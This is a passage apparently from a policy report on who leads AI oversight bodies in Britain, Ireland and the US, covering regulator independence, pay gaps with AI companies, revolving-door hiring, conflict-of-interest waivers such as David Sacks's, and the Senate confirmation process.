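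In August the Irish government appointed a chairwoman and board for a new national AI Office, which will coordinate enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). A board puts some distance between ministers and individual cases, but ministers chose this one's first members.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a separate legal entity. It grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In June of that year the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, without a prior hearing by a committee of MPs. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". He agreed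 to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems the taskforce was to examine.

Civil servants have run the institute day to day. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, came from elsewhere in government. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was interim director in late 2025. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

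A minister can change the institute's purpose as easily as replace its leaders. In February 2025, without a vote in Parliament, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The year before, he had promised to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from the department, but by the end of 2025 the government had introduced no bill to do so. The institute therefore has roughly the same legal weakness as CAISSI. It has been more stable because successive British governments have wanted it to succeed, but that support could disappear with a change of minister.

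### A change of chair at the competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a much older regulator with more legal protection. It can block mergers, and it has examined partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Since January 2025 it has also been able to impose special rules on the most powerful digital companies.

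On January 21, 2025, less than three weeks after those powers began, the government announced that the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, was leaving a little over two years into a five-year term. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds replaced him with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business until 2020. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction, meaning economic growth.

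The law allows a minister to remove the chair only on limited grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour, and nobody accused Bokkerink of either. The protection made no difference because he did not contest his departure. A chair who refused to go could have forced ministers to find a legal ground, but would then have had to work with a government that had publicly lost confidence in them. The case raised doubts about the regulator's independence from both government and industry, because ministers replaced its chair over the regulator's policy and chose someone from a company it might soon investigate.

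It is harder to show that the CMA's decisions changed as a result. In September 2024, when Bokkerink was still chair, it decided not to investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. In March 2025, under Gurr, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, but that inquiry had been running for more than a year. In October 2025 it designated Google and Apple for special regulation, which does not look like giving in to big technology companies. Panels of independent members, rather than the chair, decide the most serious merger cases.

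The chair can still influence priorities. In July 2025 one of the independent panels recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers on Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. That decision fell to the board, which Gurr then led. Recusal can keep a former Amazon executive like Gurr out of such a decision, but the authority's staff had still learned in January that displeasing ministers has consequences.

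### What a parliamentary hearing can do

Gurr's appointment took effect at once, without an open competition or a hearing beforehand. Ministers can make interim appointments this way. Candidates for permanent chair of a major regulator normally face a hearing before a committee of MPs, a step that Gordon Brown's government introduced in 2008.

Ministers have overridden unfavourable committee reports several times. In 2009 Ed Balls appointed Maggie Atkinson as children's commissioner for England after the children's committee declined to back her. Ministers also appointed Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools in 2016 despite the education committee's objections, and Tina Stowell to the Charity Commission in 2018 after MPs unanimously rejected her. The hearings have still had some effect. In 2011 Janet Finch withdrew as the candidate to chair the UK Statistics Authority after a difficult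 session. Committees usually see only the minister's choice, so they cannot tell whether the shortlist included a better candidate.

The selection process before the hearing can matter more than the hearing itself. Ministers wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the Daily Mail, to chair Ofcom, but the interview panel judged him unsuitable in 2021. The government reran the competition, and Dacre eventually withdrew.

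Since 2011, Parliament's Treasury Committee has had a veto over the appointment and dismissal of the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. MPs wanted to stop a chancellor from choosing a friendly forecaster. A government has a similar temptation to choose a friendly head for a body that reports on whether a prized AI company's models are dangerous, so the same rule would suit the AI Security Institute quite well.

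### New York and California

Some American states do use confirmation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It creates an office to oversee those developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

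The governor appoints the head of that department, the superintendent, with the consent of the state senate. The superintendent picks the department's staff, so the AI office's leader does not need senate confirmation. Senators considering a superintendent will probably ask mostly about banks and insurance, much as the US Senate asked the future director of NIST about small manufacturers. In October 2025 Hochul named Kaitlin Asrow acting superintendent, which required no senate vote. The department does have long experience examining reluctant companies, which a new AI agency would need years to acquire.

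California divided responsibility for its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, between two existing officials. Developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints. The attorney general can sue developers who break the law for up to $1 million per violation. Californians elect the attorney general every four years, so the governor cannot dismiss one for suing a company the governor wants to keep in the state. This is stronger protection from other politicians than any of the European arrangements offer. But attorneys general need campaign money and often hope for higher office, and winning an election does not show that they can judge a safety test.

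The governor of California picks two of the five board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules on automated decisions about people. The attorney general, the senate's rules committee and the speaker of the assembly pick one each, so no single politician can fill the board with allies.

### Independence in law and in practice

Political scientists have studied whether such legal differences change how regulators behave. Fabrizio Gilardi, whose *Delegation in the Regulatory State* appeared in 2008, built the most widely used measure of legal independence. It scores a regulator from 0 to 1 on the rules for its head and its board, its obligations to government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. The score for the head depends partly on who appoints them, for how long, and whether a government can dismiss them over policy. Gilardi found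 that West European governments gave more independence to regulators of markets such as telecoms and energy than to regulators of areas such as food safety and the environment. One reason is that investors in a newly opened market want assurance that politicians won't change the rules. The AI Security Institute would score low in almost every category.

Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) then compared West European regulators' legal independence with their independence in practice, both from politicians and from the companies they regulated. It concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for either kind of independence in practice. The regulator's age, its membership of networks of similar bodies abroad, and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law helped explain the gap between law and practice. This is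 discouraging for AI overseers, which are nearly all new, though the European AI Board, where national authorities meet, might in time become a useful network.

Maggetti studied a small group of regulators, and independence in practice is hard to measure. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop studied 175 regulators around the world and inferred political influence from turnover among their heads. They found that formal independence mattered a good deal. The two results are compatible, because legal protection can make regulators more independent on average and still fail in particular cases, as it did for Bokkerink.

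Legal independence can also affect whom politicians appoint. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the regulator had more legal independence. Ministers who cannot give a regulator orders have more reason to appoint someone who will do what they want without being told. Rules that protect regulators in office therefore need to be paired with rules on appointment, which Article 70 leaves to each government.

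## Why do AI overseers hire from AI companies, and what ties follow?

AI overseers recruit from AI companies because few other employers train frontier models. Governments pay far less than those companies, which affects who applies and how long recruits stay. Recruits may bring shares, friendships and strong views about AI, and some later return to the industry.

### The pay gap

In 2026 most US civil servants cannot earn more than $197,200 a year, however rare their skills. NIST, which houses the US AI testing centre, has its own pay system but the same ceiling. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. More than half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical talent, since ordinary civil-service pay is much lower. Specialists at the EU's AI Office start at somewhat over €4,000 a month before allowances, though they pay a low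 EU tax instead of national income tax.

In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with salaries of roughly $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Seven awards of that size would exceed the US testing centre's annual budget of $10 million.

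Leaving is expensive too, because employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned when they go. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later, so anyone who left it for a government job during that year probably gave up a lot of money.

US agencies have several ways to hire faster or pay more. Since December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has let them hire AI specialists without first ranking all the applicants. It can also approve "critical pay" for a post that needs exceptional expertise, normally up to $253,100 in 2026, which is less than the bottom of Anthropic's 2025 pay range. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from companies, and the lending institution may keep paying them.

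The Trump administration's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, offers about 1,000 technologists two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Several AI developers are partners, and recruits can look for jobs with the partner companies afterwards. This is a sensible way to attract young engineers, but it also makes moving from government to industry part of the program's design.

The pay gap has not stopped Britain's institute from hiring more than 100 technical staff. Some researchers join to test models from several rival companies, which they could not do at any one of them, and others think the work matters more than the money. But the gap favours certain applicants. People who have already made a fortune in the industry can afford the pay cut, and they are the most likely to own shares. Young researchers can treat a government job as training for a company job. People who think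 AI is extremely dangerous may accept low pay for the chance to do something about it, and their critics see that belief as a bias too.

### Where the staff worked before

There seems to be no public count of how many people at the American, British or European bodies used to work for AI companies, so most of the evidence concerns their leaders. Britain's institute has hired heavily from industry. In 2025 its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Christopher Summerfield, a research director, was an Oxford professor who had also worked at DeepMind.

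The American centre began differently. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five people who joined the two leaders already named, Kelly and Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist. Of the seven, only Christiano seems to have come from a frontier AI company. The others had mostly worked in government or universities. In 2026 the department chose Collin Burns as director straight from Anthropic, but replaced him within days.

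At the White House, Michael Kratsios has been helping to manage the testing centre. He worked in the first Trump administration, then became an executive at Scale AI, and returned to government in 2025. Scale AI supplies AI developers with training data, and Axios (2025) reported that Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay around $15 billion for 49 percent of it. Sriram Krishnan, who with David Sacks shaped much of the administration's AI agenda, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2026 Axios reported that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month.

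Where someone used to work is weak evidence of how they will do the job. The British institute found vulnerabilities in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic while former OpenAI staff held senior posts there. But the companies published those findings themselves, and nobody outside can tell whether the testers held anything back. Former employees may also be harsher judges than outsiders, since they know where a company tends to cut corners.

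### From government to AI companies

Elizabeth Kelly made the most direct move from an AI overseer to a company it had tested. As the overseer's director, she reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and she left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's staff profile, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

The job move is well documented, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision. Both companies signed in August 2024, about five months before Kelly left, and no one has reported that Anthropic got special treatment. Such evidence could include a softened test, a delayed report or job talks while she was still in office.

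Rishi Sunak, who launched Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the role. He had met the company once in office, at a round table in May 2023, and the government's agreements with Anthropic came after he left. The committee relied on the Cabinet Office's and Sunak's own accounts, but it did look at specific meetings and decisions. No one has published a comparable review of Kelly's case.

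The committee still worried that Sunak could give Anthropic unfair access to ministers. It barred him from lobbying the government for the company, or contacting it on the company's behalf, for two years after he left office in July 2024. The ban expired in July 2026, so it covered only about the first nine months of the job. As an MP he remains under a separate ban on paid lobbying. He said he would give his pay to charity.

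Other moves involve people with less direct power over AI companies:

- Paul Nakasone headed the National Security Agency until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the agency helps judge how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
- Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*, so he had been out of office for five years.
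- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became Anthropic's global affairs chief, as the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reported in August.

Cuéllar's case comes closest to a decision that affected a future employer. He was one of three leaders of the expert group whose June 2025 report helped shape California's frontier AI law, which now binds Anthropic. But the group mainly recommended more disclosure and whistleblower protections, which add to companies' duties. He was also an adviser, and the legislature wrote the law.

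An official who hopes for a company job might still avoid a fight without ever discussing the job with anyone. This is not visible in single cases, so researchers in finance have looked for it by comparing large numbers of regulators.

### What US law requires of an official with shares

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an outside employer or any company with which the employee is negotiating a job. Wilful offenders face up to five years in prison. The law does not apply to the president, members of Congress or congressional staff.

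A particular matter can be a contract with one company or a rule aimed at one industry, but usually not a plan for the whole economy. The effect on the employee's finances must also be "direct and predictable". The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for government ethics, quotes the federal definition in a complaint about a Justice Department official. An effect can count even if it takes years to arrive, but not if it comes only through the general economy or depends on speculative events.

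Suppose a researcher joins the US testing centre with $2 million of shares in OpenAI. A poor test result could lower the company's value, so the researcher should not take part in testing its models while holding the shares. There are three ways out:

- **Divestment.** The researcher sells the shares. Full-time officials who do this on ethics grounds can get permission to postpone the capital gains tax. But employees of private companies can usually sell only when the company arranges it.
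- **Recusal.** The researcher stands aside from all work that affects OpenAI. With so few frontier companies, this removes a large part of the job.
- **An ethics waiver.** The official responsible for the appointment gives written permission to take part despite the conflict.

Even after new officials sell their shares, a separate ethics rule normally bars them for a year from matters in which a recent employer is a party, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The Commerce Department could therefore have kept Burns on as director and given a deputy the decisions about Anthropic's models.

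To grant a waiver, the responsible official must find that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the employee's work. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules, gives advice but cannot block a waiver. In practice, an administration that badly wants to hire someone also decides whether that person's conflicts matter.

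Part-time experts come under lighter rules if they are "special government employees", whom the law defines as people an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Section 208 still applies to them, but private employers may keep paying them, even for time spent on government work, and their financial disclosures are usually confidential. However, they cannot postpone the tax on shares they sell. Congress created the category so that the government could hire a surgeon or an engineer for a few weeks without making them give up their career.

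### David Sacks's investments

Sacks had a much larger job under this status. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He had asked to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cited press reports that he did not want to sell his stake in Craft or go through formal confirmation. He took no government salary and had no regulator's powers, but he helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

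The White House gave Sacks two waivers. In the first, dated March 5, 2025, its counsel waived any conflict of interest he had in general matters concerning the digital asset industry, The Lever reported. Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, and the crypto he kept made up less than 3.8 percent of his investments. The second covered AI. Sacks was selling stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI, and the White House said he had sold or was selling over 99 percent of the holdings that might raise a concern.

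That figure depends on which holdings count. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports, based on the filings, that he had kept 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. The 438 included companies with "AI" in their names and Palantir, a data company that advertises AI-powered automation. White House lawyers acknowledged in the waiver that many of the software companies were likely to use AI materially in the future.

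The New York Times' count treats a tiny stake in a start-up the same as a large one in a defence contractor. The filings do not disclose the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales, so outsiders cannot tell how much he stood to gain. A small percentage of a very rich person's investments can also be a large sum. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) puts his net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If most of that was invested, 3.8 percent would be up to about $76 million.

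Critics objected to how much the waivers allowed as well as to the money. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). The campaign group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign. In her letter, Warren asked whether the ethics office had supported the first waiver, since Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director the month before. By May the office's acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative.

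Sacks replied that the job had cost him a great deal because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. He also said that the ethics office had approved the waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's holdings. "Approved" probably overstates the office's role, since the first waiver leaves the final decision to the White House. But his spokeswoman also said that the office had determined which types of AI investment he should sell and which he could keep. If so, someone outside the White House examined the portfolio.

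Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, defends him as competent. She would rather have a long-standing AI investor shaping policy than a senator who has to ask how Facebook makes money, and thinks the risk that his friends benefit is probably worth accepting. Her point about knowledge is fair, but someone who knew as much could have sold more of his holdings or worked under a narrower waiver. She also asks for radical transparency, which the filings did not provide.

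It is much harder to show that Sacks's investments changed policy. He pushed to loosen limits on exports of AI chips, and in May 2025 he struck a deal to send 500,000 of them, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited. The link between chip sales in the Gulf and a start-up selling office software is weak. The plan's support for autonomous drones is more closely connected to his stakes in drone makers such as Anduril, though Anduril says it was working with the Army before the plan existed. Sacks also openly opposed AI regulation and served a president who wanted less of it, so he would probably have given much the same advice without any investments.

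Section 208 makes it a crime for an official to take part in a matter despite a conflict of interest, even without proof that the conflict changed the decision. Congress wrote it this way because it is nearly impossible to prove what went on in an official's mind. A broad waiver for someone with hundreds of related stakes removes that protection where it would be most useful.

Eight Democratic and independent members of Congress also questioned whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit. In a letter to him released by Senator Warren's office (2025) in September, they calculated that he would have passed it on July 25 if he had worked every business day. The White House counted only the days on which he did government work, and never published the total. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury also introduced a bill that would have required the ethics office to agree to such waivers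 and made his financial disclosure public.

Sacks gave up the post on March 26, 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended (Reuters). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Only one of the council's first 13 members was a university scientist, compared with eight of 15 in Trump's first term (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The other members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen.

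The council only gives advice, and the ethics rules are looser for such committees. An agency can grant a waiver to a special government employee on an advisory committee if the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict, which is an easier test than the one the White House applied to Sacks in 2025. Yet Sacks has kept some influence. On June 2 he called the decision to shorten the voluntary review of new models in Trump's order from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). In September CBS News was still calling him Trump's top adviser on AI.

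His firm, Craft, has also kept its ties to lobbying. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft. Craft responded that it neither funds nor takes part in the group, and that its employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity.

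### The charge against AI safety philanthropies

In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He used the term again in autumn 2026, when AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown. Some critics make a related charge, that philanthropies worried about AI risk have placed sympathetic staff in government.

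Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the main funder linked to effective altruism. Critics said that the fellows steered attention towards extinction risks and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the licensing rules their allies favoured would protect the largest developers from competition.

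The funders also had personal and financial ties to those developers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once lived with her brother Dario, the chief executive, according to a Fortune (2025) article published after Anthropic hired Karnofsky. These ties make it hard for Open Philanthropy to claim to be neutral about the industry.

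Horizon replied that it does not choose fellows for their opinions or direct their work, and that the host offices supervise them. Outside groups have also long funded such posts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and in 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid for a group of its AI fellows there. A congressional office short of technical staff may well accept help from both companies and philanthropists. If it is a problem for outsiders to pay these salaries, the companies' money is at least as worrying as the philanthropists', since the companies have more to gain.

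The evidence of influence is better for RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped with Biden's executive order on AI, which included reporting requirements that RAND had favoured. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and was also a trustee of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. Matheny said officials were already worried about catastrophic risks and had asked RAND for analysis.

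The same month, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new AI Safety Institute, with RAND as a likely recipient. They asked how NIST would choose recipients and pointed out that much AI safety research lacked proper peer review.

The RAND case shows that a philanthropy can affect policy by paying for expertise that the government lacks. This is far from regulatory capture, because advice that officials request and can reject is an ordinary part of government. Section 208 does little about this influence, because a fellow on a philanthropic salary may own no shares and have nothing to gain from a decision. An agency can ask a recruit to sell OpenAI shares, but it can only balance a recruit's opinions by also hiring people who disagree.

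## What kind of regulator does Senate confirmation produce?

Senators can question nominees about their investments and opinions before they take office. The directors of the US AI testing centre have taken office without this step, but the heads of any AI regulator that Congress created would probably have to go through it. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm their teams?* (2025) counts about 1,340 posts that need Senate consent. The process takes months, and in contested cases it favours nominees whom a few wavering senators can tolerate. There is little evidence that it selects better managers.

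### From the White House to the final vote

The White House personnel office chooses a candidate, the FBI checks the candidate's background, and the Office of Government Ethics reviews a financial disclosure form, which becomes public. The president sends the nomination to the Senate, where it usually goes to the committee that oversees the agency. Because David Sacks was a part-time adviser, he did not have to publish his finances or appear before a committee.

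Committees gather their own information too, as Rybicki (2023) explains in *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations*. They send out questionnaires, their staff interview the nominee, and they hold hearings for most important posts. Senators use the hearings to look for conflicts of interest and to win promises about policy. The committee can then recommend the nominee, recommend against the nominee, send the nomination to the full Senate without a recommendation, or do nothing.

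Most failed nominations fail in committee, where inaction is more common than a recommendation to reject. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Understanding Committee and Floor Delays During The Senate Confirmation Process* (2024) covers 736 of Biden's nominations. Of these, 78 failed, including 57 that never left committee. The Senate confirmed 97 percent of the nominations that left committee. The full Senate can take a nomination away from an unwilling committee, but in practice this needs 60 of the 100 votes.

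The majority leader decides when the whole Senate takes up a nomination. A senator who wants to delay it can ask their party leader for a "hold", a practice that isn't in the Senate's rules. Holds work because the Senate can move quickly only if nobody objects. If someone does, the majority must file a motion to end debate and wait two Senate working days to vote on it. If that vote succeeds, up to two more hours of debate can follow for most posts (30 hours for the highest ones) before the final vote, which needs a simple majority. The Senate normally returns nominations to the president if it has not acted on them by the end of its yearly session, so opponents can sometimes defeat a nomination by delaying it.

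### Why it takes so long

Biden's nominees waited nearly 190 days on average, about 121 of them in committee and 70 for the floor vote, according to the Partnership for Public Service's Center for Presidential Transition. These figures leave out judges, federal prosecutors and some minor posts with a faster procedure. The Partnership has published two averages for Ronald Reagan's nominees, 69 days in the Center's report and 49 days in another article. It doesn't explain the difference in either, but the averages may cover different sets of nominees. Even compared with the higher figure, the wait has nearly tripled.

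The time nominees spend in committee roughly doubled between George H. W. Bush's presidency and Biden's. Their time on the floor grew about fifteenfold, mainly because the party out of power began forcing recorded votes on nominees the Senate would once have approved without one. The delay also depends on the committee. Biden's nominees spent an average of 151 days in the Commerce Committee, which handles the FTC and NIST and would probably handle an AI regulator too. Nominees from the health committee, which handles the FDA, waited 129 days for a floor vote.

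Six months of uncertainty is harder for some candidates than for others. An academic can usually keep teaching until the vote. An engineer at an AI company would have to tell their employer that they planned to regulate it, then either keep working there until the Senate acted or leave without knowing whether they would be confirmed. Delay therefore probably discourages the people with the most recent experience of frontier models, though no one seems to have measured this.

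### Confirmation in batches

Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedure for confirming nominees in September 2025, after Democrats had forced recorded votes on nearly every Trump nominee. The Senate had long been able to confirm a group of nominees together if no senator objected, but now a simple majority can do it. The majority first adopts a resolution listing the names and then votes on the whole list, with up to 30 hours of debate at each stage. Republicans made this change without the 60 votes that ending debate on the resolution would otherwise have needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025), the presiding officer twice ruled that the 60-vote threshold still applied, and each time a majority voted to overturn the ruling.

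The change covers most regulators, so the Senate can confirm FTC commissioners and the heads of the FDA and NIST in batches. It excludes most judges and the 21 highest executive posts, which include the commerce secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

Brookings estimates that a batch of nominees takes about 62.5 hours of Senate time whatever its size, and a nominee taken alone takes three and a half, so a batch saves time once it has about 18 names. The first batch had 48 and the second 108. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*, the Senate held 253 recorded votes on Trump's executive nominees before the change and only 36 between then and late February 2026. Yet it confirmed more people in that second period than under any president since at least Obama.

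Nominees still waited an average of 157 days, twice as long as in Trump's first term, because confirming them in batches does not speed up committee reviews. Some of the delay was the administration's fault. Brookings attributes the slower reviews partly to nominees who were late with their ethics forms and background checks. Trump also sent the Senate only 25 nominations in the 100 days before late February, less than a third of the usual number, so many posts were empty because they had no nominee.

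The larger effect on regulators may be that individual senators lose bargaining power. When a package needed everyone's agreement, a single senator from either party could hold it up until the administration answered a question or changed a plan. Now a senator who dislikes one nominee in a batch must persuade the majority leader to remove that nominee, or vote against the whole list. Committees remain the one place where senators examine each nominee individually, and they have to be more careful about procedure because one faulty nomination could in theory sink a whole batch. In September 2025 the Senate returned more than 30 nominations to committees that had approved them improperly, usually by voice vote.

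Confirming nominees in batches helps a president only while the president's party controls the Senate. Democrats will take control in January 2027, according to Isenstadt and Curi's story on the national cyber director's exit, and their leader will then decide which of Trump's nominees reach the floor.

### A model of the bargaining

Political scientists often treat confirmation as a bargain between the president and the "pivotal" senator, the last one whose vote the president needs. Suppose the strictness of regulation runs from 0 to 10. The president wants 2, the pivotal senator wants 6, and if the nomination fails, policy stays at 8. An 8 is two points from what the senator wants, so the senator will accept any nominee who would set policy between 4 and 8. The president prefers the laxest of these and so nominates someone who would set policy at 4.

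Now suppose the pivotal senator wants 3. If the nomination fails, policy will be five points stricter than the senator wants, so the senator will accept anything from 0 to 8. The president, who wants 2, nominates someone at 2 and gets that policy.

Senate rules help determine who the pivotal senator is. Until November 2013 the Senate needed 60 votes to end debate on a nomination, so the president usually had to satisfy at least one senator from the other party. Since then 51 votes (or 50 and the vice president's) have been enough, so the pivotal senator normally comes from the president's party when it controls the Senate. In the example, the change could have moved the pivotal senator from 6 to 3.

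The consequences of a failed nomination matter just as much. If a new agency cannot write rules until it has leaders, a failed nomination leaves policy near 0. A senator who wants policy at 6 would accept a nominee at 2, because even weak rules would be better than none. Presidents who want light regulation are therefore in a strong position when they choose the first heads of a new regulator, and the same would be true of a new AI regulator.

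In *Confirmation Dynamics*, Nokken and Sala (2000) add career staff to this kind of bargain, since staff keep making decisions whoever leads the agency. They simulate a series of appointments to an independent board and conclude that presidents gain control of such an agency when its staff pull policy in the president's direction, but typically not otherwise.

In the example above, once policy is at 4, the president and the senator cannot agree on any change, because the president wants less regulation and the senator wants more. If lax staff let policy slip to 3, the senator would like a stricter nominee, but only the president can nominate one, so policy can keep slipping to 2. If strict staff push policy up to 5, the president would like to lower it, but the senator will reject any nominee laxer than 5. The hiring of civil servants, in which the Senate has no say, can therefore decide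 whether policy moves toward the president's preference or the senator's.

The idea of a bargain has some statistical support. A 2004 study by David Nixon, cited in *Senate Gate-Keeping, Presidential Staffing of "Inferior Offices"* (Bonica, Chen and Johnson, 2015), found that presidents choose nominees whose ideology lies between their own goals and the views of important legislators. But in the simple model, the president knows what the pivotal senator will accept, so no nomination should ever fail. Real nominations fail fairly often, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the strictness of regulation.

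### Six contested nominees

Ron Binz fits the model best. In 2013 Obama chose Binz, a former head of Colorado's utilities regulator, to chair the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees gas pipelines and wholesale electricity. Pro-coal groups called him hostile to coal, which he denied. Lisa Murkowski, the senior Republican on the energy committee, said he "lacks the temperament and judgment" for the post (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Sen. Murkowski Comments on Nominee to Lead FERC*, 2013).

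The decisive opponent was a Democrat, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. CBS News quoted his complaint that Binz favoured renewable energy over other sources and accepted rising prices. T&D World noted that Manchin's opposition would have tied the committee vote, and that Obama had broken with custom by not pairing Binz with a Republican nominee. Binz withdrew on October 1 (Hallerman 2013, *Binz Withdraws Nomination for FERC Chairmanship*).

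The Senate confirmed Obama's next choice, Norman Bay, in July 2014, after the White House agreed that a sitting commissioner, Cheryl LaFleur, would remain chair for nine more months. The president made a concession to the wavering senators and got most of what he wanted, roughly as the model predicts.

Nine years later Manchin chaired the same committee and ended Richard Glick's career at FERC by refusing to hold a hearing. Biden had nominated Glick, then the commission's chair, for a second term. Manchin disliked the commission's plans to examine more closely whether new gas pipelines were necessary and how much greenhouse gas they would cause. But he gave no reason for the refusal, and according to E&E News he had recently praised Glick for making "better decisions". Bloomberg Law's *Manchin Won't Hold Renomination Hearing for FERC's Glick* (2022) reported that Manchin had attacked Biden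 days earlier for talking about closing coal plants, and observers suspected that he was punishing the president. Glick later told S&P Global (2022) that Manchin had never said what he wanted in return for his support, and that dropping the pipeline plans to win him over was never an option.

The failed nomination does not look like a bargain over strictness, but it still affected regulation. Glick had to leave at the end of the year, which left the commission with two Democrats and two Republicans. Roll Call's *FERC chairman's term could end as Manchin balks at renomination* (2022) explained that some controversial proposals would take effect automatically if the commissioners tied. Opponents therefore needed a majority to stop those proposals.

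The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar tie after the Senate failed to confirm Jeff Baran, whom Biden nominated in 2023 for another term. Republicans led by Shelley Moore Capito, also of West Virginia, argued that Baran's votes had made it harder to keep reactors running and to license new ones, and some pro-nuclear campaigners agreed. His supporters thought he took safety seriously. The committee approved him on a party-line vote, but Democratic leaders never brought the nomination to the floor, presumably because they lacked the votes. The seat stayed empty for about 18 months.

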